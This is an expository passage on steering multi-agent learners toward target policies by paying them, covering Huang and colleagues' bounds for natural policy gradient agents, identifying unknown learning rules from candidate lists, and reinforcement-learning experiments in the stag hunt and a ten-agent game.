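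Natural policy gradient can't reach a deterministic target in a finite number of rounds, because it multiplies each probability by a positive factor and so never brings a positive probability to zero. Huang and colleagues therefore aim for a nearby profile that follows the target with high probability and otherwise plays uniformly at random. If the goal function changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between profiles, a probability of random play of order $\varepsilon/L$ keeps the loss below $\varepsilon$.

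The effect on the cap is mild, because only the logarithm of this share enters $D$. Two players who hunt with probability 0.99 earn 9.88 between them instead of the maximum of 10. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the distance in log-odds, and so does each further tenfold cut in the probability of not hunting. Online gradient ascent does not need this workaround, because it adds to probabilities instead of multiplying them. A constant push moves such an agent's probability from 0.2 to exactly 1 in 500 steps of 0.0016.

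### Agents who estimate their advantages badly

Real learners seldom know their exact advantages. In the more general theorem, the agents update on an estimate $\hat A$, which may be random and biased. Huang and colleagues require two inequalities to hold in every round:

$$\big\langle\mathbb E[\hat A],\,A\big\rangle\ \ge\ \lambda_{\min}\|A\|^2,\qquad \|\hat A\|\ \le\ \lambda_{\max}\|A\|.$$

Both $A$ and $\hat A$ are vectors with one entry for each combination of agent, step, state and action. The estimate $\hat A$ must, on average, point in roughly the same direction as $A$, and it must never be too large. Exact advantages correspond to $\lambda_{\min}=\lambda_{\max}=1$.

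Because the inequalities apply to the whole list, one agent may learn in the wrong direction if the others make up for it. The condition is otherwise strict. If all advantages are zero, the estimates must be zero too, so there can be no noise when the agents are indifferent. An agent that samples a few plays of the stag hunt against a partner who hunts two thirds of the time violates the condition, because one action will usually do better by luck. An agent that updates only in the states it has visited also violates it if the remaining distance to the target lies in other states.

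An even push no longer works, because errors would accumulate. The mediator instead looks at the agents' current scores $\theta_t$ in each round and aims at the remaining distance to the target scores $\tilde\theta$. It chooses payments that make the true advantages equal to $\kappa\,(\tilde\theta-\theta_t)/\alpha$, again up to constants, so that agents with exact advantages would close a share $\kappa$ of the distance in one round. Expanding the square and applying the two inequalities gives

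$$\mathbb E\|\tilde\theta-\theta_{t+1}\|^2\le\big(1-2\kappa\lambda_{\min}+\kappa^2\lambda_{\max}^2\big)\,\mathbb E\|\tilde\theta-\theta_t\|^2 .$$

The bracket is smallest at $\kappa=\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_{\max}^2$, where it equals $1-(\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_{\max})^2$. The expected squared distance therefore shrinks by a fixed factor every round, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy:

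$$T\ \text{ of order }\ \frac{\lambda_{\max}^2}{\lambda_{\min}^2}\,\ln\frac{L\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta_1\|}{\varepsilon}.$$

The cap behaves much worse. The distance shrinks on average, but an unlucky update can make it grow, by a factor of up to $1+\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_{\max}$. The proof allows for this bad luck in every round:

$$U_{\max}=2H+\frac{2\lambda_{\min}}{\alpha\lambda_{\max}^2}\Big(1+\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}}\Big)^{T}\|\tilde\theta-\theta_1\|.$$

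This is exponential in $T$. Since $T$ is itself logarithmic in $1/\varepsilon$, the cap grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

Agents satisfy the condition with $\lambda_{\min}=1$ and $\lambda_{\max}=2$ if each tosses a coin every round to decide whether to ignore the round or learn at double speed. By the theorem's estimate, 33 rounds reduce the typical distance a hundredfold, but the exponential factor in the cap is then $1.5^{33}$, or about 650,000. These agents never need such large payments, because their distance never grows. With the mediator's choice of $\kappa$, each update either halves an agent's remaining distance or leaves it unchanged. Huang and colleagues call their cap "just a worst-case bound" and expect much smaller payments with high probability, but they don't prove that a smaller cap would be enough on its own.

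### After the payments stop

These theorems cover the profile after round $T$, but not later ones. If the target is a stable equilibrium such as (H, H), the agents stay near it without added rewards. They may soon move away from other targets.

Suppose the mediator has steered the stag-hunt players close to (H, G), so that the row player hunts with probability 0.99 and the column player with probability 0.01. Gathering is now worth 1.97 more than hunting to the row player, while hunting is worth 0.97 more than gathering to the column player. If payments stop and $\alpha=0.01$, the row player's probability of hunting falls to one half after about 240 rounds. The column player still rarely hunts by then, and the pair ends up at (G, G).

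To keep a player who mixes its actions in place, the mediator has to make all of them equally good. The cheapest way is to top up each action to the value of the best one. In a one-step game, holding a profile $\pi$ therefore costs

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\max_a Q^{n,\pi}(a)-V^{n,\pi}\Big]$$

per round, which is the sum of what the agents could gain by deviating alone. For a pure target, this is the same as the price of a $k$-implementation. Near (H, G) it comes to 2.91 per round, or about 1,455 for another 500 rounds.

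The holding cost is zero at any equilibrium, but the agents may not stay there. If the mediator aims for the stag hunt's mixed equilibrium at two thirds but leaves both players at 0.66, they move to (G, G).

Permanent payments can also be necessary for agents that do not use natural policy gradient. In a setting where the mediator also sends information to no-regret agents, *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) shows that a scheme whose average payment vanishes cannot guarantee a specific target in every game.

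### What steering costs in the stag hunt

Huang and colleagues train a steering strategy by reinforcement learning in the stag hunt, with $\alpha=0.01$, 500 rounds and a cap of 10. They do not calculate what their own construction would cost in this game, so the figures below are calculated from the update rule rather than taken from their paper. Both players start by hunting with probability 0.2 and have to reach 0.99. The mediator treats them alike, so they always hunt with the same probability $p$.

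The log-odds have to rise from −1.386 to 4.595, a distance of 5.981. Since $\alpha T=5$, an even push requires hunting to be worth $d=5.981/5=1.196$ more than gathering in every round. The game itself contributes $3p-2$, so the mediator pays $3.196-3p$ for hunting. This payment starts at 2.60 and falls to 0.23. A player collects it with probability $p$, and replacing the sum over rounds by an integral gives the expected total per player:

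$$\sum_t p_t\,(d+2-3p_t)\ \approx\ \frac{1}{\alpha d}\Big[(d-1)\ln\frac{1-p_{\text{start}}}{1-p_{\text{end}}}+3\,(p_{\text{end}}-p_{\text{start}})\Big]\ \approx\ 270 .$$

Much of this money is unnecessary, because players who hunt with probability above two thirds would learn to hunt anyway. They need 423 rounds to get from 0.8 to 0.99 unaided, which leaves 77 rounds to move them from 0.2 to 0.8. The push then has to be three times as strong, with $d=3.60$, and the payment for hunting starts at 5.00 and falls to 3.20. The same formula gives a cost of about 150 per player, a little over half the previous cost, for the same final policy.

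Other plans take the players to 0.99 or slightly beyond in the same 500 rounds:

| Plan | Largest payment | Rounds with payments | Approximate cost per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the lowest workable cap throughout | 1.61 | 500 | 425 |
| Push evenly to 0.99 | 2.60 | 500 | 270 |
| Push evenly to 0.8, then stop | 5.00 | 77 | 150 |
| Pay 10 for hunting, then stop | 10 | 28 | 130 |
| Pay once, then stop | 253 | 1 | 51 |

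Among these plans, the ones with larger payments cost less in total. A payment of $b$ for hunting costs $p\,b$ per round and raises the log-odds by $\alpha\,(b-(2-3p))$. While $p$ is below two thirds, $2-3p$ of the payment only offsets the attraction of gathering. The mediator pays this part again every round, so it saves money by getting the players past two thirds quickly. Above two thirds, the players move toward hunting without payment, and further payments only make them move faster. A mediator who treats both players alike therefore does best, or nearly best, by paying the full cap from the start and stopping as soon as the players can finish on their own in the time left.

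The single payment also costs so little because the steering cost counts what the agents collect under the policy they play before they update. The players hunt with probability 0.2 when the mediator offers 253, so each collects 51 on average, and the offer is gone by the time they have learned from it.

Insuring lone hunters cost nothing at the target in the previous section, but it saves no money on the way to the target when agents respond to exact advantages. A promise of $v$ to a player who hunts alone raises the value of hunting by $(1-q)v$ and costs $p\,(1-q)v$ on average. Because these agents respond only to the average, a flat bonus of $(1-q)v$ for hunting has the same effect at the same expected cost, and insurance needs a higher cap.

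A longer horizon lowers the theorem's cap but makes the construction more expensive. With 5,000 rounds instead of 500, the even push costs about 645 per player. About 113 of this goes to paying the players for *gathering*, because above 0.71 they would otherwise learn to hunt faster than the schedule allows. In general, the expected payment to one agent at one step is at most $H+D/(\alpha T)$, so the total satisfies

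$$C\ \le\ NH\Big(HT+\frac{D}{\alpha}\Big).$$

The amount budgeted for moving the agents does not depend on $T$, but the amount budgeted for cancelling the game's own incentives grows with every round. The total is only an upper bound on what the construction costs, and the minimum a mediator has to spend may be lower.

### Results on the least cost

Work in evolutionary game theory has found minimum-cost payments for some known learning rules. Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2019), in *Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation*, study a large population whose members meet in groups of $n$. Each member can contribute $c$ to a common pool, which grows by a factor $r<n$ and is split equally among the whole group. The share of cooperators follows replicator dynamics. An institution wants to raise this share to a given level at the lowest cost, with no deadline. They prove that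 the best reward is, at every moment, twice the amount that would cancel the defectors' advantage.

The same factor appears in the prisoner's dilemma. Wang, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Optimally combined incentive for cooperation among interacting agents in population games*, show that if cooperating costs $c$, the best incentive is $2c$ from start to finish. If the institution uses only rewards, raising the share of cooperators from $x_0$ to $1-\delta$ in a population of $n$ costs

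$$2n^2(n-1)^2c\,\Big[\ln\frac{1-x_0}{\delta}-(1-\delta-x_0)\Big].$$

The cost grows without limit as $\delta$ goes to zero, though only logarithmically.

The factor of two arises because these papers measure cost by adding up the square of the institution's spending, so one large payment counts for much more than several small ones with the same total. An incentive $u$ moves the log-odds of cooperation at speed $u-c$, and the cost per unit of progress is proportional to $u^2/(u-c)$, which is smallest at $u=2c$. If we count the money itself, the ratio becomes $u/(u-c)$. This keeps falling as $u$ grows, so the best payment is again the largest one allowed, and paying $2c$ per round spends more in total than a larger payment would.

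The cost totals in these papers also cover only the period before the population reaches the desired level. After that, the institution must keep paying at least $c$ for each act of cooperation or cooperation will decline, because cooperation is not an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Fines look much cheaper than rewards in the 2019 model. With groups of five, $r=3$ and $c=1$, raising cooperation from 50% to 99% has a squared cost of 68.57 with rewards and 7.79 with fines. A mediator limited to non-negative payments cannot use fines.

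Agents who misjudge each other's payoffs can be steered with smaller rewards. In *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), agents compare their own payoff with that of a random neighbour, which they misread, and tend to copy the neighbour if it seems to do better. Suppose that cooperators underestimate defectors' payoffs by 50%, defectors underestimate cooperators' by 10%, $b=2$ and $c=1$. By the paper's equation for the population, the reward needed to keep cooperation growing falls from 1 when cooperators are rare to about 0.58 when nearly everyone cooperates. Without errors it would stay at 1. Errors in the opposite direction make cooperation harder to sustain.

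All three papers deal with a single decision between two actions. There seems to be no comparable theorem, and no lower bound, on the least cost of steering natural-policy-gradient agents in Markov games with several states. Widmer and colleagues bound the total cost in large populations, but they assume no-regret agents.

The cheapest plans also depend most on knowing the learning rule exactly. If the stag-hunt players learn 20% more slowly than the mediator believes, the single payment of 253 brings them only to 0.65, just short of two thirds, and they slide back to (G, G). In the even push, the mediator adjusts the payments to the policies it observes. This costs five times as much, but it still brings both players to 0.97 with the same error.

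## A learning rule known only to be on a list of candidates

In the previous section, stag-hunt players who learned 20% more slowly than the mediator expected returned to (G, G) after a payment that should have been enough. Huang and colleagues also study a mediator who knows only that the true learning rule $f^*$ is on a finite list $\mathcal F$ of candidates. The mediator still knows the game and sees the policy profile in every round. It can simulate each candidate as often as it likes, but it has only one run of $T$ rounds with the real agents and cannot return them to their starting policies.

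Such a mediator can still steer the agents if it can tell the candidates apart early enough, and then has enough time and a high enough payment cap to steer agents that use whichever rule it identifies. The general bounds are loose, though. For one list of candidates that Huang and colleagues test in an experiment, their bound on the time needed to identify the rule is longer than the whole run.

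### Why payments have to depend on history

Suppose both stag-hunt players hunt with probability 0.8 and 450 rounds remain. If their learning rate is 0.01, they reach 0.99 unaided in about 423 rounds, so the mediator can stop paying. If it is 0.008, they need about 528 rounds, so the mediator has to pay more. The current profile is the same in both cases, so the mediator can distinguish them only by using the history of play. Dividing the last change in the log-odds by the advantage of hunting over gathering in that round gives the learning rate.

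With a known rule, the past has no bearing on what the mediator should do next, because the current profile and the number of rounds left determine everything that can still happen. With several candidates, the past is evidence about which one is true. The steering strategy $\psi$ therefore chooses each payment from the full record:

$$u_t\sim\psi_t(\,\cdot\mid \pi_1,u_1,\dots,\pi_{t-1},u_{t-1},\pi_t).$$

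The mediator works out this strategy on the simulators before the run starts and does not revise it afterwards. The strategy already specifies how the mediator responds to new evidence.

A multi-model Markov decision process is the problem of planning for the best average result over a finite set of models. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) confirms that policies that use history can in principle earn more than those that look only at the current state. But in its numerical tests, the history-dependent policies found by existing algorithms did worse than the simpler policies found by its own method. So a mediator benefits from using history only if it can compute a good history-dependent strategy.

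### One objective for the whole list

Write $\Delta_\psi(f)$ and $C_\psi(f)$ for the steering gap and the steering cost when the mediator uses $\psi$ and the true rule is $f$. Huang and colleagues choose the strategy that maximises

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal F|}\sum_{f}\Big(\beta\,\mathbb E_{\psi,f}\big[g(\pi_{T+1})\big]-C_\psi(f)\Big),$$

where $g$ is the mediator's goal. Since the best value of $g$ is fixed, this is the same as minimising the average of $\beta\Delta_\psi(f)+C_\psi(f)$ over the list. The weight $\beta$ is the price of a unit of the goal. If the goal is the agents' total reward and $\beta=25$, the mediator will spend up to 25 to raise the final total reward by 1.

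Every candidate has equal weight, as if the mediator thought them all equally likely. The best strategy therefore depends on how the mediator writes the list, because including two nearly identical learning rules gives their behaviour double weight.

### What the best strategy guarantees

Huang and colleagues prove two properties of the optimal strategy $\psi^*$. The first is Pareto optimality, which means that no other strategy does at least as well in both gap and cost under every candidate and strictly better in one of them under some candidate. If such a strategy existed, its average of $\beta\Delta+C$ would be lower, which contradicts the choice of $\psi^*$.

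Pareto optimality rules out pure waste, such as adding the same constant to every payment when the agents respond only to differences. But it does not bound the cost or the gap. In the stag hunt, never paying anything is Pareto optimal, because the players choose every action with positive probability, so any offer that could reduce the gap costs something. Without payments, players who start at 0.2 end up near (G, G), with a gap of about 6. A strategy that achieves the smallest possible gap can also be Pareto optimal, even at a very high cost.

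The second property limits the gap. Suppose some strategy $\psi^\circ$ has a gap of at most $\varepsilon/|\mathcal F|$ under every candidate, and the weight satisfies

$$\beta\ \ge\ \frac{U_{\max}NHT\,|\mathcal F|}{\varepsilon'}.$$

Then $\psi^*$ has a gap of at most $\varepsilon+\varepsilon'$ under every candidate. The proof compares the two strategies. The cost of $\psi^\circ$ is at most $U_{\max}NHT$, the most that a mediator can pay $N$ agents over $T$ rounds of $H$ steps. Since $\psi^*$ is at least as good on average,

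$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal F|}\sum_{f}\big[\beta\Delta_{\psi^*}(f)+C_{\psi^*}(f)\big]\ \le\ \frac{\beta\varepsilon}{|\mathcal F|}+U_{\max}NHT.$$

The costs on the left are nonnegative, so we can drop them. Multiplying by $|\mathcal F|/\beta$ then shows that the gaps of $\psi^*$ add up to at most $\varepsilon+\varepsilon'$. Since the gaps are also nonnegative, each one is at most $\varepsilon+\varepsilon'$.

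The factor $|\mathcal F|$ appears because averaging over the candidates divides a failure under one of them by $|\mathcal F|$. Suppose that one of 1,000 candidates requires a special test, which costs 1 whichever rule is true. Without the test, the gap is 1 under that candidate and zero under the others. The test raises the average cost by 1 and lowers the average gap by only 1/1,000, so the best strategy includes it only if $\beta$ is above 1,000. In cases like this, a mediator who optimises the average needs a weight that grows with the number of candidates.

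The same comparison also bounds the cost of $\psi^*$ if the mediator knows the cost of $\psi^\circ$. The average cost of $\psi^*$ exceeds that of $\psi^\circ$ by at most $\beta\varepsilon/|\mathcal F|$. With the smallest allowed $\beta$, this bound is $U_{\max}NHT\,\varepsilon/\varepsilon'$, which is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon'$.

### Telling the candidates apart

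The guarantee on the gap assumes that a single strategy works under every candidate. Huang and colleagues show that one exists if the mediator can identify the rule early in the run. After $\tilde T$ rounds, the mediator picks the candidate that gives the observed updates the highest probability:

$$f_{\mathrm{MLE}}=\arg\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \sum_{t=1}^{\tilde T}\ln f(\pi_{t+1}\mid\pi_t,\,r+u_t).$$

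The list is $(\delta,\tilde T)$-identifiable if some strategy makes this choice correct with probability at least $1-\delta$, whichever candidate is true.

A simple condition is enough for this. Measure the difference between two distributions $p$ and $q$ by the squared Hellinger distance, $1-\sum_x\sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}$, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same outcome. Suppose that in every profile the mediator can offer a steering reward under which any two candidates' predictions for the next profile are at least $\zeta$ apart. Huang and colleagues prove that about

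$$\tilde T=\frac{4}{\zeta}\ln\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta}$$

rounds are then enough.

A short argument gives the same formula without the 4. For a wrong candidate $f$, let $f/f^*$ be the ratio of the probabilities that $f$ and the true rule $f^*$ give to an observed update. The expected square root of this ratio is one minus the squared Hellinger distance, so it is at most $1-\zeta\le e^{-\zeta}$ in each round. Over $\tilde T$ rounds, the expected product of these square roots is at most $e^{-\zeta\tilde T}$. The likelihood of $f$ can match or exceed that of $f^*$ only if the product reaches 1, which by Markov's inequality has probability at most $e^{-\zeta\tilde T}$. Over all wrong candidates, these probabilities sum to less than $|\mathcal F|e^{-\zeta\tilde T}$, which equals $\delta$ when $\tilde T=\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/\zeta$.

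For example, one of Huang and colleagues' experiments has two candidates for the learning rate that the stag-hunt players share. In both, the rate varies at random from round to round with a standard deviation of 0.3, but its mean is either 0.7 or 1.0. If the draws are normally distributed, $\zeta$ is about 0.12. The number of rounds needed for an error probability of 1% is then about 180 by Huang and colleagues' formula, about 45 by the shorter argument, and 22 by an exact calculation.

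The mediator has to choose payments that help it identify the players' learning rule. In the stag hunt, if both players hunt with probability 2/3 and receive no payments, they are indifferent between their actions and do not change their strategies, so the mediator learns nothing about their learning rate. Any payment that makes one action better lets the mediator identify the rate. A payment for hunting does this and also moves the players towards the target.

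### Identify, then steer

Let the goal $g$ take values between 0 and $g_{\max}$. Huang and colleagues' existence theorem says that a strategy with a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ under every candidate exists if, for some $\tilde T<T$,

- the list is $(\varepsilon/(2g_{\max}),\tilde T)$-identifiable;
- from every profile that the first $\tilde T$ rounds can produce, the mediator can steer each candidate to within $\varepsilon/2$ in the remaining $T-\tilde T$ rounds.

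In the proof, the mediator spends the first $\tilde T$ rounds identifying the rule and then steers as if its choice were correct. If the choice is correct, the expected gap is at most $\varepsilon/2$. A wrong choice has probability at most $\varepsilon/(2g_{\max})$ and leaves a gap of at most $g_{\max}$, so it adds at most $\varepsilon/2$ to the expected gap.

The proof requires only a separate strategy for each candidate rule from round $\tilde T$ on, although Huang and colleagues word the second condition as if one strategy had to work for the whole list. If one strategy did work for the whole list, the mediator would have no reason to identify the rule. For natural policy gradient, the known-rule theorem supplies the separate strategies. The payment cap must be high enough for every profile that the first phase can lead to, including those further from the target than the starting point.

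### The bounds for 59,049 candidates

In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, ten agents each choose between two actions, A and B. The mediator wants all ten to choose A and measures success by the probability that they do. The agents have no rewards of their own, but some are greedy and learn more slowly when the mediator pays them well. There are three possibilities for each agent: it slows down once its expected payment exceeds 0.25, once it exceeds 0.75, or never. This gives $3^{10}=59{,}049$ candidate learning rules for the group. The run lasts 500 rounds, and the payment cap is 1.

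For $\varepsilon'=0.01$, the condition on the weight becomes

$$\beta\ \ge\ \frac{1\times10\times1\times500\times59{,}049}{0.01}\ \approx\ 3\times10^{10}.$$

The mediator can never spend more than 5,000 in this game. At this weight, it would spend all 5,000 even if that reduced the average gap by less than two ten-millionths, so the cost affects its choice only between strategies with almost identical gaps. Huang and colleagues use weights between 20 and 70 in their two-player experiments with an uncertain learning rate.

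Identification time depends on $\zeta$. With $\zeta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, Huang and colleagues' formula gives about 625 rounds, 125 more than the run has. Without the factor of 4, it gives about 156. If the agents update independently of each other, the mediator can identify each agent's type separately and has only 20 wrong answers to rule out, two for each agent, which takes $\ln(20/0.01)/0.1$, or about 76 rounds. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, about 30 rounds were enough.

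Using both results together takes even more rounds. To guarantee a gap of about $\varepsilon$ for the optimal strategy, the mediator first needs a strategy with a gap of $\varepsilon/|\mathcal F|$, so it must identify the rule with an error probability of $\varepsilon/(2|\mathcal F|)$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, this takes about 1,090 rounds by Huang and colleagues' formula, or about 273 without the formula's factor of 4. A mediator who cares only about the gap can use the identify-then-steer strategy directly and avoid both the extra rounds and the very large weight.

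### Infinite lists

If the learning rate could be any number in a range, the list of candidate rules is infinite. Huang and colleagues then use a finite cover, which is a finite list $\mathcal F_{\varepsilon_0}$ that contains a close substitute for every candidate. In every profile and for every payment, the predictions of a rule and its substitute for the next profile differ by at most $\varepsilon_0$ in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event.

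If two rules are this close, we can simulate them together so that their updates differ with probability at most $\varepsilon_0$ in each round. The two runs then diverge by the end with probability at most $T\varepsilon_0$, so the gap changes by at most $T\varepsilon_0\,g_{\max}$. The error in the cost is larger, because diverging early can affect the payments in every later round. Huang and colleagues bound it by $T^2\varepsilon_0$ times the highest possible cost of a single round.

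Over 500 rounds, the mediator needs $\varepsilon_0=0.00002$ to keep the error in the gap below 1% of $g_{\max}$. If the learning rate is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.3, and the only unknown is its mean, which lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the cover needs about 33,000 candidates. The error in the cost is then at most five times the highest possible cost of a single round, which is 1% of the highest possible cost of the whole run.

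A fine cover also makes identification harder, because neighbouring candidates are almost the same. If the rules vary continuously, some pair in the cover differs by at most $2\varepsilon_0$ in total variation, and the squared Hellinger distance is never larger than the total variation. Therefore $\zeta\le2\varepsilon_0$. Keeping the error in the gap below a fraction $e$ of $g_{\max}$ requires $\varepsilon_0\le e/T$, so even without the factor of 4 the formula for the identification time gives at least

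$$\frac{T}{2e}\ln\frac{|\mathcal F_{\varepsilon_0}|}{\delta},$$

which is longer than the run for any useful $e$. In practice, the mediator does not have to distinguish candidates that respond almost identically, since the same payments work for both. The existence theorem, however, requires it to find the exact candidate.

Deterministic rules cause the opposite problem. Two rules that always predict different profiles have a total variation distance of 1, however close the profiles are. The set of exact natural policy gradient rules with learning rates between 0.005 and 0.015 therefore has no finite cover, even though the mediator can calculate the rate from a single update.

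Huang and colleagues suggest neural networks as a "safe" list of candidates when the mediator knows little about the agents, because networks can approximate complicated rules. They add that such a large list would make their identification method inefficient.

### When the true rule is not on the list

All these guarantees assume that $f^*$ is on the list, except that the error bounds for covers also hold if $f^*$ is within $\varepsilon_0$ of a candidate in every profile and for every payment. If neither condition holds, the theorems do not apply to the real agents.

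The mediator can sometimes tell that the true rule is missing from its list. If it expects a learning rate of exactly 0.01 or 0.012 and the true rate is 0.008, the first update contradicts both candidates. Noisy rules are harder to rule out. The method always picks a candidate, which may fit only the payments the mediator has tried. For example, suppose the list contains only ordinary agents, but the real agent is greedy with a threshold of 0.75. As long as the expected payment is 0.5, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary one. But in the version of the experiment where greedy agents react most strongly, raising the expected payment to 1 stops the agent from learning in about 98% of rounds.

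The mediator does not need a list of candidates for some kinds of uncertainty. The previous section's theorem for agents who misjudge their advantages uses the same payments for every agent that satisfies its two inequalities. An unknown learning rate is a special case. Suppose the rate is within 20% of 0.01, and the stag-hunt players must move from 0.2 to 0.99. In each round, the mediator sets the payment so that players with a rate of exactly 0.01 would close 2% of the remaining distance in log-odds. Slower players close at least 1.6% per round, so less than a thousandth of the distance is left after 500 rounds. The largest payment is about 13.4.

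Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes*, replace the list with a polynomial learning rule fitted to data. Their mediator applies small random payments and fits the polynomial to between 4 and 11 recorded updates. The polynomial has to keep probabilities valid and move agents towards actions with higher payoffs. They prove that such a polynomial can closely approximate any smooth rule that meets the same two requirements, but not that fitting a few observations will find it. In their stag-hunt tests, where the true rule is itself a polynomial, the final probabilities missed the target by about 0.0002 on average. In matching pennies with a rule that is not a polynomial, they missed by about 0.1.

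Work since 2025 mostly replaces the list of candidate rules with a different assumption. Yorulmaz and Başar assume that the agents have low regret and let the mediator learn their preferences, as does *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025). Widmer and colleagues assume a stronger form of low regret and let the mediator learn an unknown environment. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) also treats preferences as unknown, but its agents respond to each incentive with a Nash equilibrium, so there is no learning rule to identify. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) estimates the agents' types during the run and proves that the average regret of its incentive policy vanishes.

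Low regret alone can be too weak an assumption if the steering party cannot add rewards. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies a player who steers a no-regret learner only through its own moves, without knowing the learner's payoffs. The player wants to earn, on average, as much as it could by committing to its best fixed strategy. The paper constructs two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs and proves that, for any method the player uses, some no-regret learner keeps it below that target by a constant amount per round in one of the two games. The player can succeed if it knows more about the learning rule, for example that the learner has two actions and every update raises the learner's payoff.

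With one exception, these papers don't prove that a mediator can bring Markovian agents to a chosen final profile by a fixed deadline when the agents' learning rule is missing from the mediator's list. The exception is the theorem on misjudged advantages, which covers agents that use natural policy gradient with errors that satisfy the theorem's two inequalities.

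## Computing a steering strategy: four experiments

The existence theorems for uncertain learning rules do not give the mediator a usable strategy, so Huang and colleagues compute one by reinforcement learning on simulated agents. Their trained strategies mostly bring the agents close to the target, at a cost near that of a mediator who knows the rule. The theorems do not guarantee these measured results, because the training may miss the best strategy and uses a different objective.

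### Training on simulators

When the mediator knows the agents' learning rule, steering is a Markov decision process in which the mediator is the only decision-maker. The state is the agents' policy profile, the action is the steering reward, and the learning rule determines the next state. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can search for a strategy. Huang and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a neural network by trial and error in small steps.

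In the stag hunt, a small network receives each player's log-odds of hunting and the number of rounds left. It returns four payments, one for each action of each player. Training starts from random profiles so that one network works from any starting profile. It takes less than five hours on ordinary processors.

If the goal counts only after round 500, the algorithm gets very little feedback. Huang and colleagues therefore reward the mediator for the goal in every round and train on

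$$\mathbb E\Big[\beta\,g(\pi_{T+1})+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\beta\,g(\pi_t)-c_t\big)\Big],$$

where $c_t$ is the total that the agents collect in round $t$. This objective favours speed. With $\beta=25$, two players who hunt with probability 0.2 are 5.76 short of the maximum total reward, which costs the mediator 144 points per round. It can pay them at most 20 per round. In the stag hunt this does little harm, since the fast plans in the earlier comparison were also the cheap ones, but elsewhere it could make the mediator overspend.

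### Two candidates and a running belief

With several candidate rules, the mediator needs the history, which grows every round. Huang and colleagues replace it with a belief $b_t$, which gives the probability of each candidate after the updates seen so far. The belief starts out uniform and changes by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(f)\ \propto\ b_t(f)\,f(\pi_{t+1}\mid\pi_t,\,r+u_t).$$

By a standard theorem, the best strategy that uses only the profile, the belief and the number of rounds left does as well as the best one that uses the full history. These three contain everything in the history that is relevant to the future.

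The experiment uses the two candidates from the previous section, whose learning rates vary around a mean of 0.7 (slow) or 1.0 (fast) with a standard deviation of 0.3. The mediator sees the rate directly in each round. A rate of $\alpha$ multiplies the odds in favour of the fast rule by $e^{(\alpha-0.85)/0.3}$. The log-odds of the true candidate rise by 0.5 per round on average, so after ten rounds the mediator is typically 99% sure.

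Huang and colleagues first trained one strategy for each candidate, as if the mediator knew that candidate was the true one. For each strategy, they chose the smallest weight $\beta$ that almost always brought the gap below 0.01, which was 70 for slow learners and 20 for fast ones. They then trained a belief-tracking strategy and tested all three from 25 starting profiles. Success means a gap of at most 0.01, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

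| Strategy | Success, slow learners | Cost, slow learners | Success, fast learners | Cost, fast learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to slow learners | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 10.6 ± 0.3 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 8.2 ± 0.2 |
| Tuned to fast learners | 0.13 ± 0.02 | 7.6 ± 0.2 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 5.6 ± 0.2 |
| Belief-tracking | 0.87 ± 0.05 | 10.5 ± 0.4 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 6.1 ± 0.3 |

The strategy tuned to fast learners usually fails with slow ones. The strategy tuned to slow learners succeeds at least 99% of the time with both, but it overpays fast learners by almost half. Belief-tracking avoids most of that overpayment and has an average cost of 8.3, compared with 9.4 for the slow-learner strategy. But Huang and colleagues make a small gap the mediator's first aim and low cost the second, and by that standard the slow-learner strategy is the best in the table.

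A mediator with a belief can always ignore it and pay as if the learners were slow, so belief-tracking does not have to be less reliable. The shortfall comes from the training, which Huang and colleagues found unstable, and they kept the version with the smallest gap. They also let the weight $\beta$ vary between 20 and 70 with the belief, whereas the theorem on the averaged objective assumes a fixed weight. For a tolerance of $\varepsilon'=0.01$, the theorem would require a weight of at least two million.

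The 13% success rate is hard to reconcile with the stated settings. Under the update rule, 6 of the 25 starting profiles lead to (H, H) without payments, and two players who start at 0.9 with a learning rate of 0.7 come within the tolerance in about eight rounds. Over 500 rounds, a mediator who never pays should therefore succeed from 24% of the starting profiles. The experiment may have used shorter runs or smaller learning rates than the paper states.

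### Ten agents: explore first, then exploit

In the ten-agent game, a belief would have 59,049 entries, one for each candidate. Huang and colleagues instead train a version of the previous section's identify-then-steer strategy, called First-Explore-Then-Exploit. For the first 30 rounds, the mediator follows an exploration strategy trained on simulators to make the true rule easy to recognise. It then trains a second strategy for the most likely candidate, starting from the profile the agents have reached, and follows it for the remaining 470 rounds.

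The second strategy does not use any later evidence that the choice was wrong. The mediator can train it only after round 30, so the real agents have to wait or update slowly.

All ten agents start by choosing A with probability 1/3. An ordinary agent's learning rate has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. When a greedy agent's expected payment exceeds its threshold, its mean learning rate falls in proportion to the excess, so the mediator can recognise greedy agents only by paying them above their threshold.

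Random exploration draws each payment uniformly between 0 and the cap of 1. For an agent that chooses A a third of the time, the expected payment exceeds 0.75 in only 14% of rounds, and the average excess in those rounds is 0.08. This is why random exploration needs more than 300 rounds to identify the agents' types, while the trained exploration strategy reaches nearly 100% accuracy in about 30. The mediator can spend at most 300 in those 30 rounds, out of a possible 5,000 over the whole run.

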